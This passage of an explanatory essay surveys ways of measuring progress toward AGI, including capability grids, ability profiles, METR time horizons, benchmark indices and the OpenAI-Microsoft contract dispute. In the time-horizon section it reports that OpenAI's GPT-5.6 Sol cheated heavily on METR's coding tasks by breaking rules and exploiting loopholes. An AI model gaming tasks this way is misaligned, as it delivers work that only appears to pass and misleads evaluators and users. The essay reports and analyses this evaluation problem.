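A path also lets governments prepare for different risks at different times. Morris and colleagues expect misuse and mistakes to be the main problems at the lower levels, and large job losses at "Expert". They think extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators, are most likely to emerge at "Exceptional" and above. A government that waits for a single AGI moment could prepare too late for some of these risks.

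The third reason is that disagreements about when AGI will arrive are partly about what the term means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by researchers, describes a large survey of AI experts. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues would tie plans to events that people can observe without defining AGI, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. But they also report that experts with the same definition and the same data often disagree widely, so measuring progress along a path would resolve only some of the disagreement.

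Researchers have tried three ways of marking positions on the path: levels, profiles of separate abilities, and continuous scales.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems on a grid. Each row is a level of performance. The two columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined set of tasks, from general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

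| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | Online services where people do the work |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
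| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The levels are ordered but not evenly spaced. A system that moves from the 50th to the 90th percentile overtakes 40 in every 100 skilled adults, while a move from the 90th to the 99th overtakes only nine but may well be harder. The number of levels gained per year is therefore a poor measure of the speed of progress.

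A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks, however well or badly it does on the rest. If "most" means a bare majority, a system that beats every human on 40 percent of tasks and performs like an unskilled person on the other 60 percent is "Emerging AGI", the same as a system that performs like an unskilled person on everything. To address this, Morris and colleagues would have companies report the mixture of levels in each model's documentation. That is sensible, but the mixture would then be more informative than the overall level. Because the task list and the pass mark are not settled, nobody can yet place a system firmly on the grid.

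"Levels of AGI" uses a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people use a system. The scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. The paper argues that more capable systems make more autonomy possible but do not require it. For example, a school might ban AI from an exam however capable the AI becomes.

They expected people to use AI successfully as a consultant once "Emerging AGI" existed, but as an autonomous agent only with "Exceptional AGI" or beyond. Yet in the freelance tests in the last section, systems were already allowed to work alone for up to 24 hours, although most of the results were unacceptable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) separate autonomy from capability more sharply by treating autonomy as a design decision. For example, a company can let a poor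 system send emails unsupervised, or have a person approve every email that an excellent one writes. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI used five stages: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that act for a user over several days, innovators that help invent things, and systems that do the work of a whole organisation. Each row of the DeepMind grid sets a higher standard for the same abilities, whereas OpenAI's stages mix kinds of ability with the length and scale of the work. A system could therefore reach OpenAI's stages out of order, for example by acting for days while reasoning badly.

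The grid also has only two columns, narrow and general, so a system that could do all legal work and nothing else would have to count as one or the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. According to its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, a later version proposes gradations for all four, including generality, and combines them into "agentic profiles". *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*.

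### Ten abilities at 10 percent each

Another way to grade generality is to test separate abilities and see how many a system has. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to correlate across people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the theory's domains as physical or sensory.

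Each of the ten remaining abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
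| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the points for each ability among narrower skills. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for working out what other people believe. It got two of the four points for induction and none for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback on whether each guess was right.

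Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A typical task is to recall an address that the user mentioned in an earlier conversation. Developers often compensate for this weakness by putting a whole history or set of documents into the model's prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because they need a lot of computation and fail on jobs that build up weeks of material.

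A test of long jobs will show whether the workaround fails on them. If a system with good notes remembers everything a colleague would, the capability criterion gives no reason to deny that it has a memory. Burnell and colleagues take this view, and would test how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting all ten abilities equally. A system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points for speed, though it may be unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. The choice matters only moderately for GPT-5, whose total would fall from 57 to 51 if memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80 percent equally.

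A system could have a total score of 90 with no long-term memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. They also warn that some dangerous systems, such as an AI that can engineer a pandemic virus, might arrive before AGI. A policy triggered by the total would miss these systems, so the argument about risks supports tracking particular abilities more than it supports tracking one overall level.

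The definition is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two people may grade the same system differently, and a rise in the total score between years may partly reflect a change of grader. The published scores are also dated, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' table for its frontier model.

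*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a simpler profile based on the same psychological theory. It gives a system a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of a few domains, one of which covers the senses and movement. Graders would probably agree more often when choosing among three scores than when assigning a percentage, but the scores would show only large improvements.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

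Burnell and colleagues also use ten headings, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics has no heading of its own, so a model that excels at it gains less than under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Speed is not a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to report it.

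Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, with an independent party checking both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms, and report the ten percentages as a cognitive profile.

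The human sample is the main advance on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, since a percentile shows how a system compares with actual people. Burnell and colleagues do not add up the percentiles. They say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

Beating the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than being as good as the typical person, because most people would fail it. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would pass. People who score well on one mental ability do tend to score well on others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would pass, assuming bell-shaped scores.

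Burnell and colleagues describe a system that passes this test as able to match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for whole people, because someone who is below the median on nine faculties may still be far better than the system on the tenth. The problem largely disappears at the 99th percentile, where at most 1 percent of people do better than the system on any given faculty, so at most 10 percent do better on at least one of the ten.

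The profiles in the paper are all of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build them. Researchers also don't yet know what a low score on a faculty means for a system's work. A system that plans badly will probably struggle with long projects, but researchers don't know how badly it must plan before it fails.

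### How a time horizon is fitted

Profiles are awkward for tracking change because ten numbers can move in different directions, whereas a scale gives one number. METR's time horizon is one such scale. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon is not how long the model runs. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

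As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 16-hour task. Its horizon at 80 percent success is therefore one hour, and this figure matters more to anyone who needs reliable work.

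Hours are easier to understand than points, and they don't stop at 100. But the tasks are all in software, and the freelance projects in the last section showed that human hours are a poor guide to difficulty across other kinds of work. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures to estimate the horizon from, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

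It can also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. R&D World gives the result under three ways of treating those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
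| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, or more than four doublings. Transformer reports that, by the standard rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information.

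Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer, who can't use a program that only appears to work. But Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes had been closed, so 11.3 hours may understate what it can do. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the range is so wide. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, so that the horizon measures Sol's ability, and to report separately how often Sol cheats when a shortcut is available.

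### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks instead of using one set of tasks. It relies on a version of item response theory and treats each benchmark roughly as an examiner treats a question:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of model scores.

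Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 2, with a equal to 1 for both. A model that gets 88 percent on the easy benchmark has an estimated capability of 2, and so does a model that gets 50 percent on the hard one. Epoch can compare the two models even though they took different tests, provided enough other models took both tests to show how much harder the second one is. This lets Epoch follow progress over several years, even though individual benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right.

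Epoch sets the scale of its index by giving reference models fixed scores, such as 150 for GPT-5, so the units are arbitrary. The scale also has no reference point for human performance unless someone tests people on the same benchmarks. The index can show that one model is ahead of another, or that progress has sped up, but it cannot by itself show that a system has reached AGI.

The formula also represents each model's capability as a single number. This is a fair approximation when models that do better on one benchmark also do better on most others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found that AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training. But the index treats a model's strengths and weaknesses as errors around that number, so two models can have the same index even if one is better at mathematics and the other at reading images.

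### Combining uneven scores

Those strengths and weaknesses matter because AI systems are jagged, meaning they do very well on some tasks and fail on others that people find similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

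A person's total score is fairly informative because someone with a high total is usually at least reasonable at everything. This assumption is much less safe for machines. One system could be at the 95th percentile on nine of Burnell and colleagues' faculties and at the 5th on the tenth, while another could be at the 60th on all ten.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 86 | 60 |
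| Geometric mean | 71 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 34 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 5 | 60 |
| Level, if nine of the ten must reach it | Expert | Competent |
| Level, if all ten must reach it | Below Competent | Competent |

The uneven system ranks higher under the first two rules and lower under the next two. The last two rows apply the standards of the Levels of AGI grid, treating each faculty as a task. The uneven system is one level ahead if one failure is allowed, but does not reach even "Competent" if none is. Both systems' profiles are known exactly, so more testing would not change these results.

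The four numerical rules belong to one family. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, writes it as:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, and p sets how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. With p at 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls further.

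Fourati applied this to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, using a slightly earlier total of 58 for GPT-5. Its geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean practically zero. Fourati's proposed measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent and GPT-4 a score of 7 percent. Of the two imaginary systems, the uneven one would score about 66.5 and the even one 60, so a measure designed to penalise imbalance would still rank the uneven system higher.

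GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent depends heavily on the number used in place of a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of one in a thousand, the geometric mean would be about 31 percent, nearly double, even though nobody could tell those two levels of memory apart in a test.

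Strict rules also make steady progress look sudden. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 percent on memory storage. The ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

Fourati argues for the stricter measures because abilities depend on one another, so a serious weakness in one can hold back the rest. This is convincing for memory, which a long project needs at every stage, but less so for keeping a musical beat, which is also on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. A deaf person would score close to zero on auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Taking the lowest score treats every ability as indispensable, while averaging assumes that strength in any ability can make up for weakness in another. A tester would do better to decide which abilities are indispensable,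 require a minimum score on those, and let the others make up for one another.

For a given job, the answer depends on whether someone else can cover the weakness. If the uneven system is bad at social cognition, a law firm could have it research cases while a person talks to the clients, and it would be far more useful than the even system. If it had to run the firm alone, that one weakness might ruin the business. A claim about AGI is closer to the second case, because it is supposed to hold without anyone choosing the work to suit the machine.

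A profile with ten scores can still hide jaggedness within each faculty. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports stand for the things a model knows. Half the gaps between supports are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the walk over the long gaps, so the average gap over the distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users may likewise encounter a model's weak areas more often than an average over areas suggests.

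Doubling the number of supports would cut the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80 percent of the time over the longer ones. Gans uses this to explain how a model's average can improve while its surprising failures persist. The argument is theoretical, and it applies only if a benchmark weights each area equally, however many real tasks fall within it. A benchmark that samples users' own tasks would avoid the problem. Users could also avoid it if they could see where the long gaps were, so testers have good reason to publish results task by task.

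## Objections to measuring progress along a path

Measuring progress with levels, profiles or scales assumes that a better result is a step towards AGI. But a system could improve for years without getting closer if the goal lies in another direction or doesn't exist.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1963 the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon. He later called the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In 2012 he described it as the belief that AI researchers have been moving along a continuum since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial,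 counts as progress (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, 2021).

Dreyfus had good examples from machine translation and chess. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary in the 1950s, and American government agencies then spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Bar-Hillel argued that this was because the researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the easiest ones. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program he had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice.

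Dreyfus thought these projects had stalled because people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because things at the edge of her attention affect where she looks. People also pick out what is essential in a problem and cope with ambiguity. Dreyfus concluded that tasks such as solving riddles and translating ordinary language in context were "totally intractable" for digital computers.

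Dreyfus was wrong about that. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, and language models now translate and solve riddles on digital computers. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already made fun of another of his arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

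But Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising. They followed rules that people had written, whereas today's general-purpose models are neural networks that learn from data. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who never made gold by getting better at alchemy, though physicists later made it from another metal using a different kind of science.

Mitchell repeated the objection in 2021, citing three systems that people had called steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Today's general-purpose models did not develop from Deep Blue or Watson, but GPT-4 and its successors did develop from GPT-3, so her warning was sound for the first two systems and looks mistaken for the third. Unlike the other two, GPT-3 could attempt many kinds of task without a separate program for each. This suggests that breadth is better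 evidence of a first step than an impressive result in one area, which supports Morris and colleagues' requirement for generality as well as performance.

The moon comparison is also a weaker objection to measurement than it looks. A tree 100 metres tall covers about 0.00003 percent of the distance to the moon, so anyone who measured the climb against the whole journey would see that it was negligible. The climber's mistake is to measure against the height of the tree. Progress in AI is harder to measure against the whole distance, which is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the tasks that a general intelligence should be able to do.

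The fallacy remains a serious problem for forecasts. A system's level describes what it can do now, and that description can be accurate even if the system's design will never get any further. A forecaster needs a separate argument to predict that the same methods will reach the next level. Mitchell expected common sense to be the obstacle, as Dreyfus had. By common sense she meant basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations.

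Another version of the objection is that AI is becoming more intelligent, but not along a line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that any way of reducing this to one quantity is arbitrary. On this view, even an outstanding system will sometimes fail at something obvious, and the failure does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. An excellent IQ score does not show that a system is broadly able, either. This is a good objection to a single scale but not to a profile of separate scores. It also makes a claim of AGI harder to disprove, because finding one easy task that the system gets wrong is no longer enough.

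### Abilities that work only together

Even if a continuous route to AGI exists, tests may not show how far a system has progressed along it. Goertzel argued in *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014) that general intelligence may depend on "cognitive synergy", in which abilities such as memory, perception and planning help one another. If so, a system with most of the necessary parts might do little better than one with hardly any.

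Suppose a robot needs five abilities to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and fails if it lacks any of them. A team that adds the abilities one at a time will record success rates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and then perhaps 90 percent. After the fourth test, the project would look like a failure even though it was nearly finished. The team could set easier tasks that need only one or two abilities, such as recognising a saucepan. But a program written just to recognise saucepans would probably beat the unfinished robot, so a funder who relied on the easier tests might support the wrong project.

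Language models are evidence against a strong version of this argument. Their scores on many benchmarks have risen together over several years, long before anyone could plausibly say that all the parts were in place. One reason may be that developers train much of a language model as a whole, whereas Goertzel was thinking mainly of systems built from distinct components.

A weaker version fits GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored far higher with the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, so it already had much of the ability needed to win, but the lower score barely reflected it. A tester can look for such cases by supplying the part that seems to be missing. For example, if a system fails at long projects, the tester could give it complete, accurate notes. A large improvement would suggest that poor memory was holding back its other abilities.

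### Disagreement about the destination

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that there is a single destination. They argue that people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things from AI. They think that any definition of intelligence, like any definition of health, includes a judgement about what is desirable, and that apparently neutral measures, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, hide these judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, classified definitions of AGI and found that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions.

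"General" is as disputed as "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning. In one, a system is general if it can already do many tasks. In another, it is general if people can train it to do any task. A company that adopted the first meaning would add more skills to its model, while one that adopted the second would try to improve how the model learns. Both could truthfully report progress towards AGI while developing quite different systems.

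Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call a related problem "generality debt". Researchers who promise a system that will do everything can put off deciding what it is for, who needs it and how to test it. These decisions become harder later, much as shortcuts in programming leave more to repair. They also worry that money and prestige determine the goals instead. They are somewhat sceptical even of the ARC puzzles, because a test designed to encourage new approaches can become one more leaderboard for companies to top.

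Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that Morris and colleagues avoid some of these problems by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. A public standard for levels could also state which risks each level is meant to track, so that people could see the values behind it. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. They favour many specific goals over one unifying vision, and they expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

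This is a strong case against making AGI the purpose of AI research, but a weaker one against measuring progress. Epidemiologists track the spread of a virus without wanting it to spread. Similarly, a government may want to know how many kinds of work AI can do, even if it thinks nobody should build a machine that does them all. Values still affect which kinds of work it tracks, so it should explain its choice.

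### Capability without immediate effects

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be an important event. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its builders could see whether it worked and its effects were immediate. They think observers might not agree that a company had built AGI, and that the economy would change only as businesses developed products, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. They expect this to take decades.

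The expert survey from the last section is consistent with slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues point out that its question about the full automation of labour concerned deployment as well as capability. The median date for full automation was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Question wording can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap was 104 years in a survey only a year earlier, which suggests that experts' views on adoption are far from settled.

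Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about the endpoint, and someone who measures progress along a path can accept much of it. If the effects of AI arrive gradually, a series of levels is a better guide than one announcement. But the argument counts against using levels of capability to predict when those effects will occur, as Morris and colleagues do when they associate large job losses with "Expert AGI". A system might reach that level years before most employers know how to use it.

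How long the delay lasts depends on who has to adopt the system. A hospital may need new procedures, staff training and legal approval, but a criminal who uses AI to write malicious software needs none of these. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research straight away, which could speed up the development of the next one. Sarma and colleagues therefore argue that governments should base security measures on what systems can do, but can adjust policies for workers as they observe effects on jobs. If AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research, Sarma and colleagues would want planners to reconsider any assumption that progress will be slow.

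### What the driving levels leave out

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the self-driving scale on which Morris and colleagues modelled theirs. In simplified form, its levels are:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes |
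| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

These levels describe how a person and a machine share the driving, not how well the machine drives. A campus shuttle that runs at walking pace with nobody at the controls is at Level 4, while a car that handles motorways well but needs constant supervision is at Level 2, even though it may face much harder traffic.

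In *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued that the scale's numbered levels suggest an orderly progression towards full automation and draw attention away from the people and surroundings that a vehicle depends on. Moving up a level does not necessarily make a journey safer. A Level 3 system does more than a Level 2 system, but the person may have to take over after a long time without paying attention.

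The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion about military systems in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy, because one system can be at several levels at once. A drone might hold its altitude without help, suggest a route for a person to approve, and leave the choice of target to its operator. The board wanted designers to consider how people and machines should divide the work in each part of a mission.

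A numbered scale can also make the last step look no harder than the others. Level 5 driving automation requires a car to travel on any road at any time without human help. According to a report on the website of Brooks, a roboticist who tracks such predictions, Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017. Mitchell quotes Musk's 2019 prediction of more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. The levels may not have caused this optimism, but someone who sees Level 4 next to Level 5 could easily underestimate how much harder it is to drive everywhere than to drive in one well-mapped city.

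The AGI scheme avoids part of this criticism because it rates autonomy separately. But a performance level can still depend on unreported human work, such as writing the prompts, collecting the files or choosing the best of several attempts. Anyone who reports a level should therefore also report what people did to help.

The names of the levels can also mislead. Mitchell recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against giving parts of programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Similarly, the name "Expert AGI" may lead readers to assume that a system has all of a human expert's abilities, when an expert can usually do many things that a test of expertise doesn't cover.

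The AGI scheme could be more useful with conditions like those attached to Levels 3 and 4 of driving automation. The maker of a driverless taxi has to specify where, when and in what weather it can drive itself. An AI developer might similarly state that its system matches the median accountant on tax returns when the system has complete records and does not need to question the client. This claim is much less impressive than "Competent AGI", but an employer could check it.

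### The contract that depended on AGI

Measuring progress along a path is of little use to anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for access to its technology and a share of its revenue. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that, under their agreement, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

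The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was far too vague to settle such a dispute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports from December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profits are much easier to check than intelligence, but companies have earned $100 billion from phones and oil, so profits on that scale are not evidence of general intelligence. An extremely capable system could also miss the target if competitors forced its price down.

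In October 2025, while OpenAI was restructuring, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI before then. The revenue payments would still end if the panel confirmed AGI. A panel is less likely than either company to be swayed by self-interest, but its members would still have had to choose which tasks to test and whom to compare the system with.

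The panel never had to decide. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement from 27 February 2026 in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and process for confirming it had not changed. On 27 April, they announced new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal, and Exame added that OpenAI no longer had any formal duty to announce that it had reached AGI.

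The new terms use dates and amounts of money instead. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, but only up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now sell OpenAI's models too. The definition of AGI was probably not the only reason for the change. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, notes that Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal.

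OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates because they were dividing up money, which didn't require knowing what the models could do. A safety rule, by contrast, has to refer to something about the system, because a date will pass whether or not the system has become dangerous. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted safeguards in place before each step up.

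Such a plan treats progress as a path, but someone still has to decide where each step begins, so companies could end up arguing over several thresholds instead of one. These arguments should be easier to settle if each threshold is tied to a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without help. Testers can examine that ability without first agreeing on what general intelligence is.

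### A destination that blurs on approach

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a destination whose borders blur as one gets closer. *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, similarly compares it to a holiday in New York. While the travellers are far away, they all know roughly which way to go, and it hardly matters which airport they use. As they get closer, they have to decide whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and eventually which theatre and seats. The post concludes that people now disagree so widely about whether AGI exists because it is very close.

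The comparison explains why a vague term can be useful for decades and then stop being useful. In 2002, "artificial general intelligence" was precise enough to distinguish Goertzel's book from work on chess programs, but it was too vague for Microsoft's lawyers or for anyone trying to settle the AGI claims of September 2026.

The disagreement about whether AGI has arrived is weaker evidence that it is near. People can disagree because AGI is close, or because one side has misjudged how far away it is. Simon announced in 1957 that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create", and Dreyfus disputed it, at a time when the best chess programs could barely beat a beginner.

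What people disagree about is more informative. Dreyfus could answer Simon by pointing to things the programs couldn't do, such as play a decent game of chess. Many of today's disputes, like the one over the chatbots of 2023, would continue even if both sides accepted every test result. This suggests that current systems are close to some of the things people have called AGI, though they may be far from others.

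## How the criteria judge the same system

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by the end of that weekend two prominent executives had announced that AGI had arrived, or practically had. The people who then debated this were mostly working from the same test results, so Astra is a useful case for comparing the criteria.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology news site, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual idea.

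Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gives more of his wording. He called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and thought that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He was more definite in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, which the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." However, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

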